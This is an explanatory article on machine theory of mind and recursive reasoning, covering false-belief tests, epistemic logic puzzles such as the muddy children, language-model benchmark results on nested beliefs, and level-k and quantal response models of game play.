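# Machine theory of mind and recursive reasoning about other agents

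## What it means to model another mind

Theory of mind is the ability to predict and explain an agent's behaviour by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to it. People rely on it constantly, as when a driver slows down for a pedestrian who has not looked up, or a teacher repeats a point that half the class seems to have missed. Machine theory of mind is the attempt to give this ability to an artificial agent, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a language model, and to find out whether the agent really has it. Recursive reasoning arises when the other agent is also modelling, so that Ann's choice depends on what she expects Ben to do, and Ben's choice depends on what he expects Ann to do.

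### The moved notebook

Ann puts her notebook in a drawer and leaves the room. While she is away, Carol moves it to a cupboard, and Ben watches. Where will Ann look for the notebook when she comes back?

Ben can answer correctly without thinking about Ann's mind at all. For example, he may have noticed that she goes to the drawer whenever she comes in, and answer "drawer" for that reason. But he would have given the same answer if Ann had watched Carol move the notebook, and then he would have been wrong.

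Ben could instead reason from Ann's goal: she wants the notebook and it is in the cupboard, so she will go to the cupboard. This usually works because most people are right about most of the ordinary things around them. It fails here because Ann last saw the notebook somewhere else. For a method that still works when the story changes, Ben has to keep separate records of where the notebook is and where Ann last saw it, and use the second to predict where she will go.

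Now suppose Ann did see the move, through a window, and Ben doesn't know she was there. Ann will look in the cupboard, but Ben expects her to look in the drawer. To predict what Ben will do, such as whether he will hurry if he wants the notebook for himself, an observer needs to know what he believes about Ann's belief. Ben is wrong about what Ann believes, although Ann's own belief about the notebook is true. Ann may also need to know what Ben believes about her, because if she knows he thinks she is unaware of the move, she can choose not to correct him.

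The order of a belief is the number of minds nested in it. Ann's belief about the notebook is first-order, and Ben's belief about her belief is second-order. *Logic in the Lab* (Verbrugge, 2013) numbers a reasoner's skill by what they have to model. Zero-order theory of mind concerns facts about the world, and each higher order involves modeling reasoning of the order below. Ben uses first-order theory of mind to work out where Ann thinks the notebook is, and an onlooker uses second-order theory of mind to work out where Ben thinks Ann will look.

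### The question about chimpanzees

Scientific work on this question began with Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind. They used the word "theory" because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because attributing them to others can help predict what those others will do. They tested Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee with a decade of experience in laboratory tests. They showed her short videotapes of a human actor in a cage, struggling to reach bananas that hung too high, lay outside the bars, or were blocked by a box, which in one version was full of cement blocks. The trainer stopped the tape, gave Sarah two photographs, one of which showed a solution, and left the room while she chose. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the problem with the cement blocks.

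She did about as well on problems that didn't involve food. She picked a key for an actor struggling to get out of a locked cage and a burning wick for an actor shivering beside a heater that wasn't working. When she had to choose among an intact key, a twisted one and a broken one, or among similar versions of the other objects, she made one error in twelve.

Premack and Woodruff thought that Sarah was attributing a purpose to the actor, and some knowledge of how to achieve it. They acknowledged that she might instead have been completing a familiar sequence by association, or putting herself in the actor's place and choosing what she would do there. They had some evidence against this last reading. Sarah chose the picture of a good outcome eight times out of eight when the actor was her favourite trainer, but only twice out of eight when he was a man she showed no affection for. So she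 was not simply choosing what she would do herself, but this does not show whether she tracked what either man knew. The experiment that came closest to testing that showed her an adult and a four-year-old girl at the same six tasks. Sarah mostly picked the correct outcome for both of them, ten times out of twelve in all. Premack and Woodruff conceded that the result was hard to interpret, partly because children of about that age can do all six tasks.

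Three philosophers, Daniel Dennett, Jonathan Bennett and Gilbert Harman, replied in the same year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition* (2024) explains their shared worry that when two animals are in the same mental state, one can predict the other's behavior by consulting its own state. Sarah and the actor could both see that the bananas were out of reach, so she didn't need to consider his view of the situation, just as Ben doesn't need Ann's record as long as it agrees with his. When the other's belief is false, predicting from the facts gives a different answer than predicting from the belief. In Dennett's proposed test, on which the notebook story is based, a chimpanzee watches an experimenter leave the key to a banana locker in one box, and then watches somebody else move the key to a different box. An animal that attributes beliefs should expect the experimenter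 to go to the original box.

Bennett (1978), in *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, pointed out that actions reveal what an agent thinks only if we assume something about what it wants, and vice versa. If Ann walks to the cupboard, it may be because she knows about the notebook or because she wants tea. This problem recurs throughout the technical work. Bennett also wanted experiments in which the animal's best move depends on what the other party is about to do, so that its actions would show its prediction and researchers would not have to interpret a choice of photographs.

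Passing the philosophers' false belief test is better evidence of having a theory of mind than failing it is of lacking one. Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, accept that it would be big news if a chimpanzee or a two-year-old passed. They deny that failing shows the lack of a theory of mind, because the task also takes memory, attention and language, and because much mind-reading involves no false belief. They cite an experiment suggesting that two-year-olds keep track of what a parent has missed. Children who wanted a toy from a high shelf were more likely to name it and gesture towards it when their parent had not seen it put there.

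Understanding goals and understanding beliefs may also be separate abilities. Call and Tomasello (2008) reviewed thirty years of work on chimpanzees and found solid evidence that they understand the goals, perceptions and knowledge of others, but no evidence that they understand false beliefs. Eye-tracking experiments from 2016 have since put the conclusion about false beliefs in dispute. The same debate has now begun over language models, with the concern about association returning as a concern about training data. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe the objection that models had probably been trained on the published tests, including their wording, before anyone tested them.

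### Reward, belief and best response

To build a predictor, one has to turn words like "wants" and "thinks" into quantities. In machine learning, a goal is usually expressed as a reward, a number that scores how good an outcome is for the agent. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every situation the agent may meet. Suppose Ann gets a reward of 1 for finding the notebook and loses 0.1 for each place she opens. She is 90% sure the notebook is in the drawer and gives the cupboard the other 10%. Given those beliefs, her expected reward is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.89 if she tries the drawer first and 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.81 if she tries the cupboard first. Her best policy is therefore "drawer, then cupboard", wherever the notebook really is, because the calculation uses her beliefs about its location rather than the location itself.

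Once Carol leaves Ann a note about the move, an observer can work out Ann's new policy from her reward and beliefs, but not from a copy of the policy she habitually followed on past visits.

Beliefs change with evidence, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. The probability of a hypothesis H after seeing evidence E is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E),

that is, the prior probability of H, scaled up or down by how well H predicted the evidence. Suppose Ben gives a 20% chance that Ann saw the move. He thinks she would go straight to the cupboard with probability 0.9 if she had seen it, and 0.1 if she had not. She goes straight to the cupboard. The chance that she saw the move is now 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%. But if Ann had come in for the tea, she would have gone to the cupboard with probability 0.9 either way, and Ben's 20% should stay at 20%. That is Bennett's point in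 numbers.

When two agents choose at the same time, each needs to guess what the other will do. An agent's best response is the action that gives it the best result, given what it expects the others to do. *General Social Agents* (2025) describes a game devised by Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein that illustrates this. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 extra. The best response to 20 is 19, which pays 39 shekels. The best response to 19 is 18, and so on down to 11, to which the best response is 20.

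A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to the others, so nobody gains by changing alone. No pair of fixed numbers qualifies in this game, since at least one player always wants to undercut the other or return to 20. The symmetric equilibrium is a set of probabilities under which every number a player uses earns the same on average. Asking for 20 earns 20 for certain. Asking for 19 must match that, so 19 + 20 × P(the other asks for 20) = 20, and the probability of 20 is 5%. The same calculation gives 10% for 19, 15% for 18, 20% for 17 and 25% for 16, which leaves 25% for 15.

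According to *General Social Agents*, 73% of human participants asked for 17, 18 or 19, compared with only 45% in equilibrium. An equilibrium describes players whose expectations of one another are all consistent, but predicting a particular stranger requires knowing how far that stranger actually reasons.

### Counting minds and counting steps

Game theorists measure this by depth of reasoning, the number of steps of "I respond to what you would do" that a player takes. A player who asks for 20 because it is the largest number has taken no steps, a player who asks for 19 has taken one, and a player who asks for 18 has taken two. Level-k models in economics label players by this count.

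Psychologists count orders of belief, which can be one fewer than the steps of reasoning a player takes. A player who asks for 19 because people tend to ask for 20 has taken one step, but he needs only an expectation about behaviour, like an expectation about the weather. *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* (2023) defines a level-1 player this way, as someone who responds to a belief about what opponents do. Such a player need not attribute any belief to the opponent, so his theory of mind can be zero-order. The player who asks for 18 expects the other to ask for 19 *because the other expects 20*. He has taken two steps and used first-order theory of mind, because he holds a belief about the other player's belief.

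The gap closes if the next player up thinks of the simplest player as having a mind. Someone who thinks "she'll ask for 20 because she wants the money" has attributed a desire to her. If theory of mind is defined to include desires, he has used first-order theory of mind at his first step. Experimenters can sometimes check whether players do this. *What Drives People's Choices in Turn-Taking Games, if not Game-Theoretic Rationality?* (2017) describes a trust game by Evans and Krueger in which participants had to open windows on a screen to see the payoffs. Quite a few looked at all of their own payoffs but only some of the opponent's, which the paper counts as less than first-order theory of mind. They could still have had some expectation about the opponent's move and responded to it.

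Depths of recursive reasoning reported in psychology and game theory need careful comparison. Premack and Woodruff remarked that about four steps of embedding ("Harry doubts that Mary knows that John thinks...") make people uncomfortable. *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011) cites experiments in which people playing games reasoned at a depth of between one and two levels. Part of the gap may come from where each count starts. The rest is probably a real difference between following a nested sentence and using one to decide what to do.

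An action also doesn't always reveal the depth of reasoning behind it. In the shekel game, a player who reasons ten steps ends up back at 20, the same choice as a player who reasons zero steps. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) describes a worse case, a simplified negotiation over a fixed stock of items. The best response to a proposal is to ask for everything the other side left out, so two steps lead back to the opening proposal. As with Sarah's photographs, different reasoning produces the same choice, so an observer can't tell a player of depth two from one of depth zero.

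The method a designer needs depends on what she has to predict. Epistemic logic is a formal language for statements such as "I know that you know". In *Predictive Theory of Mind Models Based on Public Announcement Logic*, Top, Jonker and colleagues use it to build predictive models of people. Inverse planning uses Bayes' rule to infer, from an agent's actions, the goals and beliefs that would have made those actions sensible. An interactive POMDP is a planning model for an agent that is uncertain about both the world and the other agents' models, including their models of the agent itself.

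| What one needs to predict | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What someone knows, including about others' knowledge | Epistemic logic | Does Ann know that Ben saw the notebook move? |
| A choice in a game | Level-k and related models | Will the other player ask for 19 or for 18? |
| A goal | Inverse planning | Ann walks past the drawer to the cupboard: notebook or tea? |
| The reply to one's own plan | Interactive POMDP | If Ben hides the notebook, where will Ann search, given that she expects him to hide it? |

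## Stating who knows what about whom

Sentences such as "Ben doesn't know whether Ann knows that he knows" are hard to follow. Epistemic logic turns them into formulas that a program can check. In this logic, an agent who is unsure about something considers more than one state of affairs possible. Logicians call each complete state of affairs a possible world. An agent knows a fact if it is true in every world she considers possible.

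### Worlds and the links between them

Change the notebook story a little. Ann now knows that Carol may have moved the notebook, and that Ben was in the room the whole time. Ben saw Carol move it, but he isn't sure whether Ann was watching through the window. Three worlds cover the case:

- World 1: Carol moved the notebook to the cupboard and Ann didn't see it. This is the actual world.
- World 2: Carol left the notebook in the drawer.
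- World 3: Carol moved the notebook to the cupboard and Ann saw it.

Each agent has an accessibility relation, a set of links from each world to the worlds the agent considers possible there. In world 1, Ann's links go to worlds 1 and 2, and Ben's go to worlds 1 and 3. In world 2, Ben's only link goes to world 2 itself, because he would have seen that nothing moved. The knowledge operator K then has an exact definition:

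The formula K_i φ is true in a world w if and only if φ is true in every world that agent i considers possible in w.

Let p be "the notebook is in the cupboard". In world 1, K_Ben p is true because p holds in worlds 1 and 3, the two worlds Ben considers possible. K_Ann p is false because Ann considers world 2 possible, and p fails there. But Ann does know that Ben knows where the notebook is, since he knows it in both worlds she considers possible. Ben does not know that Ann is ignorant, because he considers world 3 possible, and in that world she knows where the notebook is. *A Model for Knowledge*, a chapter of the 1995 textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge* by Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi, works through a model with the same structure. It also explains that worlds 1 and 3 must stay separate, although the notebook is in the same place in both, because they differ in what Ann knows.

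To model knowledge, logicians usually link two worlds whenever the agent has the same information in both. Every world is then linked to itself, so whatever an agent knows is true. Beliefs can be false, as in the original story, where Ann considered only world 2 possible although world 1 was the actual one. To model belief, logicians therefore drop the requirement that every world be linked to itself, and usually require only that the agent consider at least one world possible. An agent has a false belief when every world the agent considers possible differs from the actual one on the point in question.

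Two more operators describe groups. E φ means everyone in the group knows φ. C φ means φ is common knowledge: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* gives the example of students who each come to class knowing that the instructor will be late, while each thinks that nobody else knows. If one of them says so aloud, it becomes common knowledge.

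A program can check C φ without going through an endless list of conditions, because C φ is true in a world exactly when φ is true in every world reachable from it by following anyone's links for any number of steps. In the notebook model, p is not common knowledge, because Ann's link leads to world 2. But it is common knowledge that Ben knows where the notebook is, since he knows it in all three worlds.

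### The muddy children

Suppose three children, Ann, Ben and Carol, have been playing outside. Ann and Ben have mud on their foreheads, and Carol is clean. Each child can see the other two foreheads but not their own. Their father says, "At least one of you is muddy." He then asks repeatedly whether any child knows if their own forehead is muddy, and those who know answer at the same time. According to *Muddy Waters* (van Ditmarsch, 2025), puzzle books have included riddles of this kind since at least the 1930s.

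Ann, Ben and Carol are each either muddy (M) or clean (C), so there are eight possible worlds. The actual world is MMC, with the letters in the order Ann, Ben, Carol. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) traces this case, in which the number of possible worlds falls from 8 to 7 to 4 to 1.

| Event | Worlds deleted | Worlds left |
|---|---|---|
| Before the father speaks | none | MMM, MMC, MCM, CMM, MCC, CMC, CCM, CCC |
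| "At least one of you is muddy" | CCC | MMM, MMC, MCM, CMM, MCC, CMC, CCM |
| Nobody answers the first question | MCC, CMC, CCM | MMM, MMC, MCM, CMM |
| Ann and Ben answer the second question | MMM, MCM, CMM | MMC |

The silence after the first question rules out every world with exactly one muddy child, because that child would have seen two clean faces and answered. Ann sees that Ben is muddy and Carol is clean, so she has been choosing between MMC and CMC. With CMC ruled out, she knows she is muddy. Ben has been choosing between MMC and MCC, and he learns that he is muddy in the same way. Carol sees two muddy faces and still can't choose between MMC and MMM. She learns that she is clean only when the others answer the second question, because in MMM nobody could have answered it.

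Before their father spoke, all three children could see mud, so everyone knew that somebody was muddy. But not everyone knew that everyone knew it. Ann thought CMC was possible, and in CMC Ben would see two clean faces and think CCC was possible. The announcement removes CCC for everybody at once. *A Model for Knowledge* proves that without it the children could answer "no" forever and learn nothing. In every world each child would consider two worlds possible, so everyone would expect every answer to be "no". With the announcement, if k children are muddy, they all answer "yes" to the k-th question.

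### Why lost messages prevent common knowledge

The father's announcement works because the children hear it together and see each other hearing it. Agents who communicate over an unreliable channel can't see each other receive a message. In the coordinated attack problem, two generals are camped on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses his army. They can communicate only through messengers, whom the enemy may capture.

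The first general sends "attack at dawn". If the messenger arrives, the second general knows the plan, but the first doesn't know that the second knows it. The second sends a confirmation, but he doesn't know whether it arrived. Each delivery adds one level of knowledge, and no finite number of deliveries produces common knowledge.

More confirmations don't help. Suppose some plan never leaves a general attacking alone, and take the smallest number of deliveries after which both attack. Whoever sent the last message can't tell whether it arrived, so he attacks either way. The other must then attack even if the message is lost, so one delivery fewer would have been enough. That contradicts the assumption that the number was the smallest, unless the generals attack without any messages. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) proves the general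 result that messages can't create common knowledge when their delivery isn't guaranteed.

The generals demand certainty, which real agents rarely do. Rubinstein's electronic mail game (1989) shows that the problem can persist even when players accept some risk. Suppose Ann and Ben both do best to stay at home on most days, but on one day in five there is an opportunity. If both go out that day, each gains 10. Anyone who goes out alone loses 20, and anyone who stays at home gets 0. Only Ann can see whether there is an opportunity. If there is, her computer sends a message to Ben's, his automatically confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a 1% chance of being lost. Each player sees only how many messages their own computer has sent.

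On an ordinary day Ann stays. If Ben receives nothing, the chance that it is an ordinary day is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.01), or 99.75%, so he stays too. If Ann's computer has sent one message and received no reply, either her message got lost, with probability 0.01, or Ben's reply did, with probability 0.99 × 0.01. The first is slightly more likely, at 50.25%, and in that case Ben stays. Going out would therefore earn her at most 0.4975 × 10 − 0.5025 × 20, a loss of about 5, so she stays. The same reasoning applies to Ben after one confirmation and to every later step, so neither player ever goes out, however many messages arrive. Rubinstein found this paradoxical and doubted that a real player with 17 messages on the screen would stay.

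The confirmations cause the trouble. If the computers stopped after the first message, Ann could go whenever she sent it and Ben whenever he received it. Ann would expect 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7, and neither would want to change. They would still lack common knowledge, but each would be confident enough of what the other would do.

People often get common knowledge from a shared event without working through each level of "I know that you know". David Lewis described how in *Convention* (1969). Everybody has to notice the event, see from it that the others have noticed it, and draw the same conclusions from it. Lewis wrote about reasons to believe, which a person can have without thinking each of them through.

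### Aumann's theorem

Common knowledge also limits how far people can disagree. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two agents start with the same prior probabilities, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge between them, then those current probabilities are equal, even if the agents have different private information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version assumes a finite number of worlds, each with a prior probability above zero. The entry also notes an implicit assumption that the agents have common knowledge of which worlds each of them can tell apart.

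The proof starts with all the worlds reachable from the actual one by following either agent's links. If Ann's probability is common knowledge, it is the same number throughout this set. The set divides into groups of worlds that she can't tell apart, and if the probability is 50% in every group, it is 50% in the whole set. The same reasoning applies to Ben's probability. Both numbers are therefore the prior probability of the event given the same set of worlds, so they must be equal.

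Two agents can know each other's probabilities for an event and still disagree. Suppose Carol draws a card from 1 to 4, all equally likely. She tells Ann whether it is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and tells Ben whether it is a 4. Ann and Ben both know these rules. Carol draws the 1. Ann's probability that the card is a 1 or a 4 is then 1/2, Ben's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's. They still disagree because Ben thinks the card might be a 3, in which case Ann would think it might be a 4. If Ben says "one third" aloud, he publicly rules out the 4. If Ann then says "one half", she rules out the 3, because with a 3 she would now say zero. Ben moves to 1/2, and they agree.

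Without a common prior, the disagreement can last. If Ann started at 90% and Ben at 10%, and neither has any evidence, telling each other their probabilities gives neither a reason to change them. The theorem also assumes that both update by Bayes' rule without mistakes. Two people who keep disagreeing may have started from different priors, so their disagreement doesn't show that either is irrational.

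### Private events and generated tests

Dynamic epistemic logic adds events to these models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) defines a public announcement of F as deleting every world where F is false and keeping the links between the remaining worlds. The formula [F!]G means that if F is true, G is true after F is announced. A simple fact becomes common knowledge once somebody truthfully announces it, but some statements don't. For example, "The notebook is in the cupboard and Ann doesn't know it" becomes false as soon as Ann hears it.

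Private events are more complicated, because the agents disagree about what happened. Baltag, Moss and Solecki developed a logic for them in *The Logic of Public Announcements, Common Knowledge, and Private Suspicions*. The usual method is to draw a second diagram, whose nodes are events and whose links show which events each agent thinks may have occurred, and then pair every world with every event that could happen in it. An agent considers a pair possible if she considers both its world and its event possible.

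Suppose neither Ann nor Ben knows whether the notebook is in the cupboard or the drawer. Carol whispers "cupboard" to Ann, and Ben notices nothing. There are two possible events, the whisper and nothing, and a truthful whisper can happen only in the cupboard world. That gives three pairs of world and event: cupboard with whisper, cupboard with nothing, and drawer with nothing. In the actual pair, cupboard with whisper, Ann knows where the notebook is. Ben considers only the two "nothing" pairs possible, and Ann doesn't know the location in either, so he wrongly believes that she doesn't know. If he suspected a whisper, he would also consider the actual pair possible and would be unsure whether she knows.

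These rules are mechanical, so a program can generate a situation, compute who knows what, and describe the situation in words. The program derives the answer key from the model, so no annotator has to judge the answers. Sileo and Lernould's *MindGames* (2023) used this method to test language models, partly because published tests may appear in their training data.

Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026) used it in *Beyond Memorization* to test whether models that solve the muddy children puzzle are reasoning about knowledge or recognising a familiar problem. They generated 1,400 puzzles with ten agents each, and the model answered as one of the ten. Some puzzles told a classic story, such as the muddy children, and others told a new one with the same logic, such as gymnasts who know everyone's result but their own. In half of the puzzles each agent saw all the others, so the answer follows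 from a formula. If k agents are muddy and the announcement was "at least q", the muddy ones know that they are muddy in round k − q + 1. In the other half each agent saw a random selection of the others, and the program computed the answer by deleting worlds. The researchers asked only about the round in which the model's character could first know the answer.

The scores below are macro F1, which balances accuracy on the "yes" cases and the "no" cases and has a maximum of 1.

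| Model | Classic story, full view | New story, full view | Classic story, partial view | New story, partial view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 235B (thinking) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

Changing the story barely affected accuracy when everyone could see everyone else, so the models had not just memorised the classic wording. Gabay and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy under partial views to pattern-based reasoning, in which a model matches the puzzle to a known template and applies its solution. That may be right, but the partial-view puzzles are also harder. With ten agents and an announcement of "at least eight", 56 worlds remain possible, and there is no shortcut that avoids working through them. GPT-5's results support their explanation better,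 because it did much worse with the classic stories than with new ones that had identical logic. The prompt also told models to answer first and explain afterwards, which may have lowered the scores of those that did no hidden reasoning. Five other models, including Claude Opus 4.6, scored between 46% and 52% on the ordinary muddy children puzzle, which is about chance, and the researchers left them out of the main comparison.

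More recent models also do poorly when a question requires them to keep several views apart. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates stories from records of who saw which event and who knew about it, a simpler system than full dynamic epistemic logic. It points out that "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" is an easy question if all four watched the cake move together. It therefore counts how many different events are needed to answer all the layers of a question. In Hi-ToM, an earlier benchmark, only 3 of the 120 fourth-order questions needed four different events. In 138 of its 600 questions, two copies of the same question had different official answers, a mistake that a computed answer key should prevent.

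On questions written to need a separate event for every layer, four models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 73.5% at first order and 20.0% at fourth order when they answered directly. With extended thinking, they averaged 60.5% at fourth order. People scored 6.7% at fourth order in a small pilot, though they couldn't reread the stories.

### Choosing between logic and probabilities

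A correct answer in the logic holds for ideal reasoners, who know everything that follows from the facts they know. This property is called logical omniscience. A logically omniscient chess player who knows the rules also knows the best opening move. The muddy children puzzle also requires common knowledge that all the children reason perfectly.

Suppose instead that Ben is the only muddy child and is slow. He sees two clean faces, fails to conclude that he is muddy, and stays silent. Ann sees one muddy face and a silent round, and wrongly concludes that she is muddy too. She has deleted the actual world, in which only Ben is muddy, and no later announcement can bring it back. If she used probabilities instead, she could allow for his mistake. Suppose she starts with a 50% probability that she is muddy, and thinks Ben would miss the answer 30% of the time if he were the only muddy one. If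 she is muddy, he is certain to be silent. After the silence, her probability of being muddy is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3), or about 77%, and she can wait for more evidence.

The size of the model is a further limit. With n independent yes-or-no facts there are 2^n worlds, so ten children require 1,024 worlds and thirty require more than a billion. Checking a formula takes time polynomial in the size of the model, but the model grows exponentially with the number of facts. *Comparing State-Representations for DEL Model Checking* (2025) examines compact ways to store the worlds, which help when the worlds follow a regular pattern.

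The model of who knows what also has to match the story. You et al. had language models turn each story into records and let a program work out the answers. On a subset of 90 questions, the program got 73.1% right with the language models' records and 100% with correct ones. The perfect score is unsurprising, since the answer key follows the same rules as the program, but it shows that the errors came from translating the stories into records. Other methods have language models draw up belief graphs.

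Logic suits a problem when the designer can list the relevant events, each agent either observes an event or doesn't, and she needs a guarantee. She might use it to check that a protocol never reveals a secret to the wrong party, or to write a test whose answer key is certain to be correct. Probabilities are better when the evidence is noisy, when agents make mistakes, or when a decision depends on how likely something is. In the electronic mail game, logic shows that there is no common knowledge with either one message or endless confirmations. The designer needs probabilities to show that Ann and Ben can coordinate in one case but not in the other.

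She can also combine the two by giving each world a probability. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024) does something similar for statements about what an agent believes. Its model infers from the agent's search for keys what the agent probably believes about their location, then uses this to estimate how likely the statements are to be true.

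## Predicting the choices of players who reason a few steps ahead

Unlike the perfect reasoners in the muddy children puzzle, people playing a game for the first time usually reason only a step or two ahead, and they make mistakes. Behavioural game theorists model how people actually play. They first specify what a player would do without thinking about the others, then model more thoughtful players as responding to simpler ones, and allow for errors. They use past choices to estimate how common each kind of player is, and test the model on games they didn't use for the estimates.

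### From a simple rule to a hierarchy

Suppose everyone in a room picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. The average can't exceed 100, so there is no point in guessing above 66.7. If everyone realizes this, there is no point in guessing above 44.4, and repeating the reasoning lowers the limit toward 0. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0.

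A level-k model starts instead from a level-0 player, who usually picks at random. Random picks average 50. Each higher level best-responds to the level just below:

s_k = BR(s_{k−1}),

where s_k is the strategy of a level-k player and BR is the best response. In this game a best response multiplies the expected average by two-thirds, so a level-k player guesses 50 × (2/3)^k. That gives 33.3 at level 1, 22.2 at level 2 and 14.8 at level 3. (A player's own guess also moves the average slightly, which the model ignores.)

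A level-3 player in this model thinks that everyone else is at exactly level 2. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) proposed the cognitive hierarchy, in which a player expects a mixture of all the lower levels. They assumed that levels in the population follow a Poisson distribution with mean τ, so the share of players at level k is

f(k) = e^(−τ) × τ^k / k!

A level-k player knows the relative sizes of the groups below her but ignores players at her own level and above. She therefore gives each lower level h the probability f(h) / (f(0) + … + f(k−1)). With τ = 1.5, 22.3% of players are at level 0 and 33.5% at level 1, so a level-2 player expects 22.3 / (22.3 + 33.5) = 40% of the others to be at level 0.

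| Player | Weight on level 0 | Weight on level 1 | Weight on level 2 | Average she expects | Her guess | Level-k guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 100% | | | 50.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Level 2 | 40% | 60% | | 40.0 | 26.7 | 22.2 |
| Level 3 | 27.6% | 41.4% | 31.0% | 35.9 | 23.9 | 14.8 |

The cognitive hierarchy guesses fall more slowly because every player expects some of the others to pick at random. Even a player who reasons to unlimited depth would guess about 22, because the average guess across the whole population is 33.5.

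*Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (Ebrahimi, Ilami and colleagues, 2026) shows that level-k and the cognitive hierarchy are two ends of one scale. In its model, each player mostly sees others who reason almost as deeply as she does, as on a ranked leaderboard, and assumes they are typical. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how representative her view is. At 1 she plays as in the cognitive hierarchy, and as the setting approaches 0 she plays as in level-k. At 0.5, the level-2 player in the table would put only 25% on level 0 and guess 25.

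### What people guessed

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran this experiment in classrooms with 15 to 18 people per session and a prize of 20 marks, then about $13. The target was two-thirds of the average guess in four sessions, one-half in three, and four-thirds in three. In the first round of the two-thirds sessions, the average guess was 36.73, so the best guess would have been about 24.5. Nobody picked 0. One guess in ten was above 67, although 66.7 always does at least as well as any higher number.

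Nagel tested whether the guesses clustered at particular steps by drawing a band around each predicted number and comparing the guesses inside the bands with those in the gaps between them. Almost half of the guesses fell in the bands for step 1 (30 to 37) and step 2 (20 to 25), and few fell in the gap between those two. In every version of the game, only 6% to 10% of guesses were at step 3 or beyond. The clustering was too strong to attribute to chance.

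Using two-thirds instead of one-half helped to show where people start. With one-half, a player who starts from 50 and repeatedly halves it goes through 25 and 12.5, as does a player who starts from 100 and repeatedly rules out guesses that are too high. With two-thirds, starting from 50 gives 33.3 and 22.2, while starting from 100 gives 66.7, 44.4 and 29.6. The guesses did not cluster around this second series alone.

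Neither hierarchy fits everything Nagel found. The cognitive hierarchy with τ = 1.5 predicts an average of 33.5, not far from the observed 36.73, but it also predicts that level-2 players guess 26.7, which is in the gap that people mostly avoided. Lowering that guess to 25 would require a τ of 3. Level-k's predicted guesses match the clusters, but it can't predict an average without an estimate of how many players are at each level.

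Each group played four rounds and saw the results after each one. When the fraction was below one, guesses fell from round to round. Nagel concluded that people were adjusting to what had just happened rather than learning to reason more deeply, because the most common depth stayed at two when she counted steps from the previous round's average instead of from 50.

### Allowing for mistakes

Models that assume players always best-respond rule out the worse options that real players sometimes pick. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, collected 142 two-player games from ten earlier studies. In 82% of them, every Nash equilibrium assigned zero probability to some action that people had taken. A model that assigns zero probability to an observed choice can't be fitted to the data, so it has to allow for errors.

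In quantal response, people make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. The usual version is the logit formula:

P(a) = exp(λ × EU(a)) / Σ_b exp(λ × EU(b)),

where EU(a) is the expected payoff of action a and the sum runs over all the actions available. At λ = 0 the player picks at random, and as λ grows she comes closer to a best response. The value of λ depends on the unit of payment, so a λ for payoffs in dollars has to be divided by 100 when the payoffs are in cents. In a quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995, every player follows this formula and correctly anticipates how often the others will err.

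Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, tested games in which people play much as Nash equilibrium predicts, and then changed the payoffs so that they no longer did. One of these was matching pennies, in which one player wants the choices to match and the other wants them to differ. These are the payoffs in cents for the altered version, with the row player's first:

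| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 320, 40 | 40, 80 |
| **Bottom** | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

In the original version, the payoff of 320 was 80, and 48% of row players chose Top, close to the equilibrium figure of 50%. Raising the payoff to 320 leaves the equilibrium figure at 50%, because the row player's probabilities have to make the column player indifferent between Left and Right, and the column player's payoffs are the same as before. The column player's equilibrium probability of Left drops to 12.5%, which makes the row player indifferent too, since Top has an expected payoff of 0.125 × 320 + 0.875 × 40 = 75 and Bottom has an expected payoff of 0.125 × 40 + 0.875 × 80 = 75.

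In fact 96% of row players chose Top to try for the 320 payoff, and 16% of column players chose Left. The equilibrium prediction was nearly right for the column players but badly wrong for the row players.

Quantal response equilibrium gets the direction right. With λ = 0.05, it predicts 82% Top and 22% Left. If the column player chooses Left 22% of the time, Top has an expected payoff of about 101 cents and Bottom about 71. The difference of 30, multiplied by 0.05, is 1.5, and 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)) is about 82%. The same calculation for the column player, given 82% Top, gives 22% Left. But no value of λ raises the prediction for Top above about 85%, so the model underpredicts how often people chose Top.

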